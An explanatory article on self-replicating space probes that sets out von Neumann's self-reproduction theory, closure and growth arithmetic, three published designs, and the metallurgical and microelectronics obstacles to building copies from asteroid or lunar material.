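# Self-replicating space probes: feasibility, control and governance

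## What is a self-replicating probe, and where did the idea come from?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds in space. It would land on an asteroid or a moon, mine and refine what it needs, make parts, assemble a second spacecraft and send it off to do the same elsewhere. No one has built such a machine. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could in principle copy itself. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, found no evidence that he ever connected such machines with interstellar exploration.

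The literature deals with three machines that are easy to confuse. The first, a replicating factory, stays where it lands. It digs up soil on the Moon or an asteroid and uses it to build a second factory beside the first, along with whatever else its owners want. NASA's 1980 summer study, whose proceedings were published as Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), proposed one for the Moon. *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), on the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, notes that the study had no direct interstellar aim. A lunar factory needs no engine of its own, and a radio command from Earth reaches it in little more than a second.

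A replicating probe that travels within the solar system has to make both a factory and a spacecraft, with engines, tanks, navigation equipment, and propellant for the trip to the next asteroid. Commands from Earth take minutes or hours to arrive, which is short compared with the months or years that construction would probably take.

To copy itself, an interstellar probe has to build another starship. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a vehicle that carries 443 tonnes of replicating equipment and burns some ten million tonnes of fusion fuel. The equipment must replace all of that fuel before a copy can leave. The answer to a question sent home from even the nearest star would take more than eight years to arrive. Evidence that a lunar factory could copy most of its own parts is therefore weak evidence that a starship could, and a control method that works on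 the Moon may be useless at another star.

### Von Neumann's universal constructor

All three machines are based on the same theory. Von Neumann presented it in lectures in 1948 and 1949, began a long manuscript in 1952 and left it unfinished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks edited the lectures, corrected and completed the manuscript, and published the two together as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The tape recording of the 1949 lectures was poor, so Burks filled gaps in the text from listeners' notes.

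Von Neumann started from an apparent difference between organisms and machines. Organisms produce their equals, and over evolutionary time they have given rise to far more complex descendants. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full plan of the other one plus the equipment to carry it out, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann concluded that machines above some threshold of complexity can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, while those below it can only make simpler ones. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate.

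To show that the upper region exists, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. There were about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and switches that carry signals. The machine is a universal constructor, meaning that, given the right instructions, it can build any machine these parts allow. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) summarizes this as I_b + M_a → M_b, where machine *a* receives the instructions for machine *b* and builds it. Self-replication is the special case in which *b* is the same as *a*, and it requires four components.

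The constructor, A, reads a description of some machine X and assembles X from the surrounding parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns any description into two identical ones. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order. The fourth component is the description, φ(X), a chain of parts that encodes in binary the successive steps for building X. In the replication cycle, X is the machine A + B + C, which starts with φ(A + B + C) attached to it.

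1. C starts B, which turns the description into two copies.
2. C starts A, which reads one copy, consumes it and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The result is a second machine with its own description, which can repeat the process. Burks added that the first machine cannot, because it has given its description away. The number of complete replicators therefore stays at one unless B makes three copies instead of two, in which case the first machine keeps one copy and the cycle ends with two complete replicators.

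Von Neumann argued that the design isn't circular, even though C has to handle a machine that includes C. He had defined A, B and C to work for any X before choosing a particular one, so he could then legitimately choose A + B + C as X.

In this cycle, the description serves first as data to copy and then as instructions to follow, and the scheme needs both. If the machine only followed the description, the new machine would have a body but no description, and the line would end after one generation. Including the description among the things described would not solve this, because the longer description would also need describing, and so on without end. In von Neumann's later version of the theory, where machines are patterns on a grid of squares, a machine that fits in a rectangle of α × β squares needs a description of at least 2αβ + 12 squares, so the description can never fit inside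 the machine. Freitas gives the sizes for that version as a body of 80 × 400 squares, or 32,000, with a description 150,000 squares long.

Copying avoids the regress because the copier duplicates the chain link by link without interpreting it. A copier of fixed size can therefore copy a chain of any length.

Von Neumann had the machine work from a description of itself, rather than inspect itself, for a mainly practical reason. Inspecting a working machine means prodding its parts to see how they respond. This prodding may set off other parts and change the machine. A description is passive, so it can be read without this problem. He also suspected that full self-inspection would lead to a logical paradox, but that suspicion looks too strong, since Freitas reports two later schemes by Richard Laing in which a machine replicates by inspecting its own passive parts.

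Biologists later found that living cells also reproduce using a stored description. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison, ribosomes and their supporting machinery correspond to A, the enzyme DNA polymerase to B, and the molecules that switch genes on and off to C. DNA is the description, which the cell both translates and copies. The match is loose in places, since cells do a good deal more.

Two extensions make the theory more applicable to a spacecraft. If the description covers A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, each cycle also produces D. For a probe, D would be the engines, the instruments and everything else that replication does not require. The theory also allows for copying errors, which are unintended changes in the description that pass from a machine to its copy. An error in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the copy unable to replicate, but an error in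 the part that describes D does not prevent replication, so every later generation inherits it.

A probe doesn't need universality, though, because a machine that can build only itself still replicates. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that self-reproduction does not require universal construction. Pesavento also got a simplified version of the grid machine running on a computer, some forty years after it was designed.

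The proof leaves out most of the engineering. It assumes an endless supply of ready-made parts, and von Neumann said that this assumption threw "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also set aside fuel and energy, meaning to return to them later. Taylor and Dorin (2020) add in *From Idea to Reality* that the machine cannot maintain itself, so any outside damage could stop it. Freitas partly defends the assumption of ready-made parts, since people also depend on ready-made air, water and food from their environment. But he concedes that a starprobe would have to make its own girders, motors and microchips from the rock, ice and gas it found.

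### Closure, seeds and the arithmetic of growth

Engineers use closure to measure how much of that missing half a design covers. Closure is the share of a machine's parts, material or energy that it can supply for its own copy without imports, and the figure depends on which of these is counted. Suppose a one-tonne machine makes 950 kilograms of each copy from local rock and needs 50 kilograms of electronics from Earth. Its closure by mass is 95%, but its closure by kinds of part could be far lower, because electronics contain many kinds of part in very little mass. If the first machine carries electronics for twenty copies and no more arrive, only twenty copies can be made, despite the 95% closure by mass.

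The seed is the first machine or factory, built on Earth, from which all the copies descend. It need not resemble the finished product. Freitas's 443-tonne seed, for example, would first grow into a large factory on a moon of a giant planet, and the factory would then build the next starship.

Build time and doubling time both measure how fast a probe replicates. Build time runs from a probe's arrival at a site to the departure of its first copy. Doubling time is how long the number of machines takes to double while material and energy are plentiful. The two are equal only if every copy starts work as soon as it is complete and every older machine keeps copying. Travel between sites lengthens the doubling time. A machine that makes one copy and then stops, like von Neumann's constructor with only two copies of its description, never produces a doubling, because only one machine is ever at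 work. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Freitas's design. Freitas and Merkle give its seed equipment a doubling time of 53.7 years, while Freitas put the time between generations of complete probes at about a thousand years.

With a constant doubling time T and N0 machines at the start, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

If a single seed makes only more seeds, and their number doubles every T = 53.7 years, there will be 1,024 seeds after ten doublings (537 years) and about a million after twenty (1,074 years).

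The formula holds only while nothing runs short, and in the same example power would run short before material. Each seed draws 412 megawatts at the outset, so about a million would draw roughly 430 terawatts, more than twenty times what humanity uses today. Freitas puts the heaviest comets at up to 10^18 kilograms. Even if every gram of such a comet were usable, 41 doublings would consume nearly all of it in about 2,200 years, and the forty-second would require another comet of the same size. For probes that travel between stars, the number of reachable sites also limits growth. They cannot occupy more stars than lie within the distance they have had time to cross, and that number grows at most roughly as the cube of the elapsed time, a rate that exponential growth eventually exceeds. Growth that starts out exponential therefore flattens, so it is useful to know which shortage would limit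 a given design first.

### From messenger probes to probes that multiply

Ideas about machines that make machines are older than von Neumann. Taylor, in a later supplement to his work with Dorin, traces them to the inventor John Adolphus Etzler in the 1830s and 1840s and to the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy in 1916. The interstellar probe has a separate origin, in the early search for alien radio signals. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, doubted that an advanced society would aim powerful transmitters at every promising star for years. He thought it would more likely send a modest probe to each of perhaps a thousand stars within about 100 light years. Each probe would orbit its star, listen for radio signals, and repeat any it heard back to the senders as an unexplained echo until someone replied. These probes do not replicate, so the home society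 must build every one, and the cost rises with each additional star.

Replication removes that cost, or at least moves it to the destination. According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Michael Arbib was the first to suggest self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. He imagined machines that would copy themselves each time they had travelled a fixed distance from home, and immediately asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Nigel Calder and Chris Boyce discussed the idea informally at the end of the decade.

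In 1980 Freitas published his starprobe design, the first quantitative engineering study of a self-replicating probe, and NASA's summer study examined the lunar factory. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the absence of such probes from the solar system is evidence against the existence of other civilisations. In November, *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) compared replicating probes with Bracewell's and found the replicating ones superior for searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to distances beyond 100 light years. Bracewell had in mind a search almost exactly at that threshold, so on their figures his probes were a reasonable choice for nearby stars but a poor one for exploring the galaxy.

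None of this settled whether anyone can build the machine. The engineer Alex Ellery thinks so, and *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes the technology as already under development. His case depends on the half of the problem that von Neumann set aside, especially how much of itself a machine could make from rock. It is also unclear whether anyone could stop the copies once they were loose. In *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, Cooper (2014) warned that spreading probes could do harm as well as good. The two questions are linked, because a machine that relies on microchips from Earth stops multiplying when its supply runs out. That limit weakens as machines make more of their own parts.

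## What designs exist, and how much of itself could each one copy?

Three designs include enough numbers to compare. The NASA team's lunar factory and Freitas's starprobe both date from 1980. The third, from Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), is a spacecraft with a body about the size of a large suitcase.

| | Lunar factory | Starprobe | Small probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed mass | 100 tonnes | 443 tonnes | about 70 kg, plus stored parts |
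| Source of material | lunar soil | a small moon and the atmosphere of a giant planet | asteroids |
| Power | 1.7 MW, solar | 412 MW, fusion | 18 m² of solar panels |
| Time to the first copy | about 4 years | about 1,000 years | not given |
| Claimed closure | 90–100%, by chemical element | 100%, by assumption | about 70%, by mass |

### The lunar factory

The case for replication on the Moon began when an earlier group, the Telefactors Working Group, considered making a million tonnes of solar cells there. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that a 100-tonne plant that could not replicate would need 6,000 years to do it.

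The NASA team's seed also weighs 100 tonnes. After landing, five paving robots spend a working year melting lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Casting and laser-cutting machines turn these into parts, which other robots assemble. A canopy of solar cells supplies the power. The factory mainly grows outward from a disc 120 metres across, though it could also build a separate seed and send it elsewhere. Growth counts as replication here because the factory makes another 100 tonnes of its own components each working year.

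The team chose a mass of 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year instead of calculating them. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, 100 tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and one year was a "strawman" figure. The team then estimated that machinery able to replicate in a year would have a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and draw 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Most of the spread comes from the chemical plant, whose power demand alone could be 0.38 to 11 megawatts. Because 100 tonnes falls within the estimated range, the team considered feasibility tentatively demonstrated, but it called its figures "only crude estimates".

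In its growth table, the team allows two calendar years for each working year. Setting up takes the first working year, so the factory reaches 200 tonnes four years after landing and doubles every two years after that. Twenty years after landing, it amounts to 512 seeds. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all existing seeds work together to build the next one, so N seeds finish it in 1/N of a working year. The total then grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling, and reaches 12,367 seeds in the same twenty years. This total is 24 times as large, but reaching it requires thousands of factories to share one job without losing any time.

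To estimate closure, the team asked how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element it needs. For each element n, it defined an extraction ratio

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n),

where O_n is the element's share of the finished machine, I_n is its share of lunar soil, and E_n is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team set at 0.93. The ratio gives the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machine. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is one-fifth aluminium needs about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram to supply it. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750. The same soil can yield one element after another, which means that the scarcest element sets the total.

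With the team's list of 18 elements, the factory reaches full closure at a ratio of 45, which means digging 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. With the 84 elements of Freitas's starprobe seed, the ratio is 2,984. On either list, a ratio somewhere between 2 and 14 covers more than 90% of the mass. Making the last few per cent requires far more digging than all the rest, and the team thought it might be cheaper to import 5–10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings.

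All of this is closure by element, and a factory can have every element in a ball bearing and still be unable to make one. Parts are harder because making one may require a machine that has new parts of its own. If each part adds k further parts on average, a list of N parts grows to N/(1 − k), which is finite only if k is below 1. With k = 0.9, a thousand parts become ten thousand. The engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list must end somewhere, since all existing machines have a finite number of parts and are made by a smaller number of machines. This is correct, but a closed set of machines could be as large as Earth's whole industry, and the argument doesn't show that one fits into 100 tonnes. The team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

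### The starprobe

A probe at another star can't wait for vitamin parts from Earth, so Freitas aimed for full closure. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star. A replicating probe has to stop, so it must carry braking fuel all the way to its target. This is partly why Freitas's ship weighs about 200 times as much as Daedalus.

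On arrival, the seed lands on a moon about 100 kilometres across, orbiting a giant planet. The moon provides the metals, and the planet's atmosphere provides the fusion fuel, helium-3 and deuterium. About 21 balloon-borne plants extract the fuel at any one time. These plants wear out, and filling one starship's tanks uses up 560 of them.

Freitas calculated that the landed seed machines would need 390,000 years to build a starship directly. In his design, the seed therefore first spends 500 years making more of itself, growing at about 1.3% a year into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then builds one starship in another 500 years. The seed takes over a 412-megawatt power plant from the ship that brought it, but its machines use only about 18 megawatts at first.

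The factory has to dig up about 61 billion tonnes of rock for each ship. Two-thirds of this is for molybdenum, a metal that makes up only about a ninth of the ship's mass without fuel. As on the Moon, a few scarce elements account for most of the work, so a designer could save more by replacing molybdenum than by improving the diggers.

Electronics caused a different problem. Freitas estimated that a one-tonne robot could make only about 30 kilograms of chips a year. At that rate the seed would need some 700 tonnes of chip-making robots, well over its own total mass. His solution was to have half of the robots build only more of their own components for 267 years, after which they all reorganize themselves into chip-makers. This requires the machines that shape hull plates and the machines that make chips to consist of much the same modules, which is not how any chip factory on Earth works.

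The description of the ship and the factory takes up about nine trillion bits, and the seed carries six copies of it. The factory's computers read two copies at a time and check a third if the two differ.

Freitas assumed full closure. He took his list of 84 elements from the materials consumption of US industry in 1972–1976 and compared it with what a moon and a giant planet should contain. He also assumed compact fusion reactors, and ore refineries ten times as productive for their weight as those of his day. He acknowledged that no one had made a design study of a starship that size, so its ultimate feasibility was unknown. Borgue and Hein object that Freitas's paper and similar proposals for very large probes give no concrete system architecture.

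### The small probe

Borgue and Hein asked what a probe could copy with technology that existed in 2020 or was close. They divided it into six modules:

- power generation, which supplies the electricity
- resource harvesting, which collects asteroid material with a robotic arm and processes it
- replication, which prints new parts from that material
- propulsion, which moves the probe between asteroids with jets of heated propellant, helped by the gravity of planets
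- control, which runs the copying
- telemetry, tracking, command and instruments, which covers the radio, the computers and the scientific equipment

The robotic arm also assembles the finished parts into a new probe.

The designers wanted 3D printing for the replication module, because one printer can make many shapes and wastes little material. They compared seven kinds of printer and chose one that uses "metal clay", a paste of metal powder and an organic binder. The printer squeezes out the paste in layers, and heating then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. It weighs 5 kilograms and draws 50 watts. Printing with a laser on a bed of metal powder makes strong parts, and material from an asteroid would probably arrive as powder. But a laser printer weighs over 100 kilograms, draws a kilowatt and needs a flow of gas to hold the powder down in weightlessness. It is also complicated,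 which would make it hard for the probe to copy. The metal for the clay would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so the probe might have to visit two kinds of asteroid to make one copy.

This probe's reliance on solar power confines it to the inner solar system. Sunlight delivers 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth but only 50 near Jupiter. There, 18 square metres of panels would produce 180 watts of electricity if the cells converted a fifth of the light, which is roughly what the harvesting equipment alone needs. Farther out, the probe would need nuclear power. Borgue and Hein estimate that asteroids contain 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of uranium and thorium. Even at the higher figure, extracting one kilogram of these metals would require processing almost 3,000 tonnes of rock, and a reactor might also need enriched uranium. The Moon and Mars are richer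 in both metals, but landing and taking off there would require more propellant and stronger parts than this probe could make.

A larger machine might settle on the Moon instead. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers the Moon an ideal manufacturing base and argues that a visiting probe could build a nuclear reactor from lunar resources. His example is Magnox, an early British reactor type that ran on unenriched uranium, so the probe would not need to enrich its fuel. He makes the argument to work out what traces alien probes might have left, and it remains a proposal.

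The small probe carries its microelectronics from Earth because the printers that make solar cells and circuits are complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms. To copy one of those printers, the probe would need more raw material and better manufacturing equipment, which it would also have to copy, and it would soon grow towards the size of Freitas's factory. Borgue and Hein judged the AI of 2020 unable to run anything so large, so they kept the probe simple enough for people on Earth to help manage. The imports include computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, cables and the electrical parts of motors. The probe makes its own structures, antennas and mechanical parts.

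On this basis, Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70% of its mass, and that the scheme would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. Their mass figures suggest that the advantage is small. They count 47 of the probe's 70 kilograms (67%) as replicable, but 45 of those 47 are mining and printing equipment. An ordinary probe doesn't need that equipment and weighs 25 kilograms, while each copy built in space needs 23 kilograms of imports. Each copy therefore saves only 2 kilograms of launch mass, so it takes 23 copies to offset the extra 45 kilograms on the first probe. If the probe could replicate exactly 70% of its mass, the imports would fall to 21 kilograms and 12 copies would be enough. Borgue and Hein's own cost comparison puts the break-even point at about 17 replications, or 7 if the replicable share rises to 75%.

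Even 67% may be too high. Borgue and Hein list the circuitry and cables of the mining and printing equipment among the imports, yet their 47 kilograms appear to include all of that equipment. If electrical parts account for more than 2 of the equipment's 45 kilograms, a copy needs more imported mass than the total mass of an ordinary probe, and the scheme never pays off. The comparison also covers only launch costs, and Borgue and Hein concede that a replicating probe might cost more to develop.

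### Why partial closure is not replication

Suppose a 100-kilogram probe has a closure of 70% by mass. Each copy needs 30 kilograms of imported parts, so a stock of 300 kilograms yields ten copies, and then growth stops. In general, a probe of mass m with closure c and an imported stock S can produce

S / ((1 − c) × m)

copies. With the same stock, 90% closure gives 30 copies and 99% gives 300. Only at 100% does the limit disappear.

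Sharing the stock among the copies doesn't change the total. If every probe copies itself as soon as it can, one probe becomes two, then four, then eight, using 210 kilograms of parts. The remaining 90 kilograms are enough for three more copies, so the fleet stops at eleven. For the first three rounds, its growth would look just like that of a fully self-replicating machine.

Von Neumann's constructor also relied on ready-made parts, but every copy could draw on the same endless supply. The small probe's only microchips are those loaded on Earth, so a copy with the full description and machinery still cannot reproduce unless its parent passes on some of them. When the supplied parts are complex enough, "reproduction" can mean very little. In the NASA team's extreme example, a robot only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself.

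Deliveries from Earth would keep the fleet growing, but not exponentially. If 300 kilograms of parts arrive each year, the fleet gains ten probes a year, whether it already has twenty or two thousand.

Partial closure can still be a useful place to start. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a lunar industry that can't fully replicate at first but makes more of its own equipment with each generation. People on Earth would operate the early machines remotely, and the industry would become autonomous later. In the paper's simple model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow to 156 tonnes of equipment, so at least 92% of the final mass is local. These imports support a transition to fuller closure, whereas the small probe's closure stays at 70% until its stock runs out. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why we see no alien civilisations,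 calls full replication "a strong and dangerous requirement" and bases its hypothesis on a lesser capability.

### What has been demonstrated

The NASA team proposed a four-phase development programme, which is still a convenient way to measure progress. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and gives the copy its program. The copy must then build another to prove that it can replicate too. In phase B, the robot also assembles other useful products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots and has to make the parts itself, including those for the machines that make parts. In phase D, it receives only soil and ore.

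Simple versions of phase A exist. By 1980 Freitas could cite machines by Penrose, Jacobson and Morowitz that replicated in specially prepared surroundings, and Borgue and Hein cite later work on robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules. These machines show that the logic of replication works in hardware, but they provide little evidence about closure, because people made all the difficult parts. Borgue and Hein cite no machine that has completed phase C or D.

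But engineers have carried out some of the steps separately. The spacecraft Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx collected material from asteroids, though they brought back only about 5 grams and 120 grams, respectively. The small probe would need at least 47 kilograms for each copy. Astronauts have had a plastics printer on the International Space Station since 2016, and the European Space Agency added metal printing there in 2024. On Earth, the company Planetary Resources printed an object from powdered meteorite, and another team drilled into icy soil in a vacuum chamber to test a way of extracting water.

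In all three designs, the full sequence of refining metal from rock on site, turning it into accurate parts, and assembling those parts into a machine that can do the same again is still only theoretical. Freitas suggested testing his starprobe in our solar system, which would require launching only the seed, but the first result would take about a thousand years. In 2020, Borgue and Hein thought their probe could fly within ten years. It would attempt phase D for its brackets and frames, while its electronics would still be at phase A.

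## Which parts are hardest to make away from Earth?

The NASA team thought its lunar factory might import ball bearings, which every wheel and robotic arm would need. A bearing is only a set of steel balls rolling between two steel rings, but to make one from an asteroid, a probe would have to find ore, separate out the useful minerals, refine the metal, alloy it, shape it and test the result. At each step, industry on Earth relies on something that an asteroid or the Moon lacks.

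Peter Marinko is a metallurgist who has spent his career in industrial process engineering. His article *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), published on Centauri Dreams on 10 July 2026, ranks four problems from easier to harder: concentrating the minerals, extracting the metal, making the last few per cent of the parts, and surviving the flight to another star. Three days later, he responded to readers' comments in *What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026), conceding several points and maintaining the rest.

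### From rock to a steel bearing

Miners on Earth start with ores, in which water, heat and time have already concentrated a metal. Most asteroid rock never went through that process. The best source of iron is an asteroid that contains metallic iron. Ellery's design in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* assumes a type that is half silicate minerals and half an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. In lunar soil, most of the iron is chemically bound to oxygen.

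Marinko's first objection is that ore is hard to separate in weightlessness. Mills on Earth crush ore and sort the grains in water, where heavy ones sink and bubbles carry others to the surface. Both depend on gravity. Magnets and electric fields could sort dry grains, but Marinko says that nobody has demonstrated this at industrial scale, and that both methods work poorly on fine, sticky, electrically charged dust. Some readers suggested spinning the factory to imitate gravity. That would let grains sink, but the probe would have to build a rotating plant for every copy. This step is easier on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity.

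Steelmakers remove the oxygen from iron ore with carbon or hydrogen, in furnaces lined with refractories, materials that withstand extreme heat. Making a refractory lining also takes a very hot furnace, so it is hard to see where the first lining would come from. Marinko knew of no study that had worked through this loop as a process flowsheet, which lists the material and energy entering and leaving each step.

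The readers partly changed his mind. He accepted that carbon is common in space, since some meteorites are 3–5% organic matter, though a factory would still have to concentrate it. He also accepted that a probe could melt nickel-iron without a lining, by heating it with an induction coil while a magnetic field holds it away from any wall. The metal would lose more heat this way, because it would have no crucible to insulate it. A bare one-kilogram ball of iron at its melting point would radiate roughly two to three kilowatts, which the coil would have to replace continuously.

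Levitation doesn't help with iron oxide, because removing the oxygen means holding a hot, corrosive mixture in a container. Marinko pointed out that a furnace can remove the oxygen without melting the iron. The Swedish company Höganäs has made iron powder this way for decades, and a factory can press and bake the powder into finished parts. But the method takes long furnaces filled with hydrogen or carbon monoxide, and these need linings too. One reader, Abelard Lindsey, estimated that developing refractories for space would take a decade or two. Marinko called the estimate fair and now counts the problem as a research task.

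Ellery proposes the carbonyl process for iron that is already metallic, because it avoids furnaces. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at 55°C and normal pressure, and with iron at 175°C and 100 times that pressure, to form compounds that evaporate easily. The vapour carries the metal away from the rock, then breaks down into pure metal and reusable carbon monoxide. The process therefore both extracts and purifies the metal, but it needs strong pressure vessels and tight seals.

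Pure iron is too soft for a bearing. A common bearing steel contains about 1% carbon and 1.5% chromium, and each needs its own source and separation equipment. Ellery keeps his list of materials short partly to avoid this, and chooses alumina, a ceramic made of aluminium and oxygen, for parts that must be hard.

Shaping the steel causes more trouble. Steel shrinks by about 7% as it solidifies, so every mould has to allow for that. Specks of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start cracks in a bearing under load. On Earth much of this oxide floats out of the liquid steel, but in weak gravity the steel and the molten rock may freeze together. Marinko conceded that sunlight could supply plenty of heat, but objected that more heat does not make the steel any cleaner.

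Finally, the factory has to test the bearing. To check that a ball is round to within a thousandth of a millimetre, it needs a gauge more accurate than the ball. A factory on Earth buys gauges from specialists and replaces a broken lathe with a new one, but a probe would have to carry or make both. An inaccurate gauge could let faulty bearings into every machine built afterwards.

### Why chips are harder than bearings

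Marinko's third objection concerns the last few per cent of the parts, which include bearings, sensors, electrical insulation and microchips. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil. Glass, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and hard to apply to thin wires. Ellery's list includes glass and ceramics, but also silicone, which is flexible and which a factory could make from silicon, carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Silicone answers part of the objection, but making it would require another chemical plant.

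Chips have no comparable substitute. Silicon is plentiful in rock, but chipmakers need it with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, because traces of other elements change how it conducts electricity. They build circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines add or remove material according to the pattern. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times and have to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres.

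The supporting machines are the larger problem. A lithography machine contains lasers, lenses, precision motors and many chips, and each of these comes from a factory with its own special equipment. In the NASA team's sum for how a parts list grows, *k* would be close to 1. Marinko estimates that a chip plant needs tens of thousands of specialized inputs and suggests that shrinking the plant into a seed "may be the entire problem."

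Lindsey, who works in the chip industry, noted that a plant in space would not need the vacuum chambers that many steps in chipmaking require on Earth. He still considered chips by far the biggest hurdle and hoped for a process that builds them up directly instead of carving them out layer by layer. Marinko agreed and had no alternative to suggest.

Ellery, in *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, reaches much the same conclusion about the Moon. The usual reagents are scarce there, the process requires extreme temperatures and tightly controlled conditions, and the plant would cost too much. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), however, predicts that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build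 them on Earth. Better robots would solve the labour shortage, but they would still need all the specialized inputs.

### How far vacuum tubes could replace chips

Ellery proposes avoiding the problem by replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which early computers used as switches. A hot tungsten cathode gives off electrons, and a nickel anode attracts them. A small voltage on a nickel grid between the two controls the flow, so the tube can switch or amplify a current as a transistor does. The other main materials are glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Lunar minerals and nickel-iron meteorites could supply all these materials.

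Vacuum tubes are one part of Ellery's plan to print electric motors and electronics from about ten materials. He argues that any machine in a factory is an arrangement of motors with a control system, so a factory that can make motors and electronics can make the rest. Converters that use hot cathodes, as the tubes do, would supply power, and flywheels based on the motors would store it. Reusing the same few techniques reduces the equipment and the description that each copy needs. In *Lunar Demandite*, he concludes that lunar resources can, with certain provisos, supply every functional material in a spacecraft.

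Using vacuum tubes would limit a probe's computing power. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, used almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and drew 150 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilograms and 8.6 watts per tube, including its other parts. By Ellery's figures, a modest control chip has 2,200 logic gates and a modern computer about 500 million. At ENIAC's ratios, and with only one tube per gate, the control chip would become a three-tonne machine drawing 19 kilowatts, almost four times what Borgue and Hein's probe could generate near Earth. The modern computer would weigh about 700,000 tonnes. Smaller tubes would reduce these figures, but not by enough.

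Ellery agrees that a conventional computer made of tubes is impractical. He proposes analogue neural networks, circuits in which each artificial neuron adds up its input voltages, weighted by the strength of each connection. He cites a theorem that such a network can do the work of a logic circuit of *z* gates with fewer layers. But as he states it, the number of neurons can grow as *z*^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero, so the theorem does not guarantee fewer parts. He also cites a proof that nine neurons are enough for a universal computer, which could in principle run any program, though the proof does not show that such a computer would be fast.

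Memory would be heavy too. Ellery would store the description in magnetic cores, tiny rings that hold one bit each. Freitas's starprobe needs nine trillion bits, so even if each ring weighed only a tenth of a milligram, one copy of its description would weigh 900 tonnes, twice as much as Freitas's whole seed. Ellery's factory would be simpler and need a shorter description, but the description would have to be hundreds of times shorter for the memory to weigh only a few tonnes.

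Ellery's group has tested the idea twice. It first simulated a network with two input neurons, three hidden neurons and one output neuron, using vacuum tubes as the adjustable connections. Each part of the circuit worked separately, but the complete network failed to learn, and Ellery suspected the adjustable connections. The group then built a real network of similar size and mounted it on a small rover. Two infrared sensors detected obstacles within 9 centimetres, and the network steered by stopping the wheels on one side. The rover got past several obstacles, so the test showed that a simple analogue circuit can learn to steer. But it did not test vacuum tubes, as the amplifiers contained transistors. A microcontroller board drove the wheels, and people adjusted the connections by hand during training, following the errors that the circuit calculated.

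Ellery says an interstellar probe must be fully autonomous, able to interpret images, plan and form hypotheses, but nothing his group has built from his short list of materials comes close to doing this. Marinko's probe avoids the difficulty by carrying its computer from Earth as a vitamin part.

### What has worked so far

The most complete result from Ellery's group concerns raw material. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports that the group turned simulated lunar highland soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. Magnets first concentrated the mineral anorthite, which contains calcium, aluminium, silicon and oxygen. Two rounds of hydrochloric acid then separated it into calcium chloride, silica and alumina. Finally, an electric current removed the oxygen from the alumina in molten salt at 900°C, leaving aluminium.

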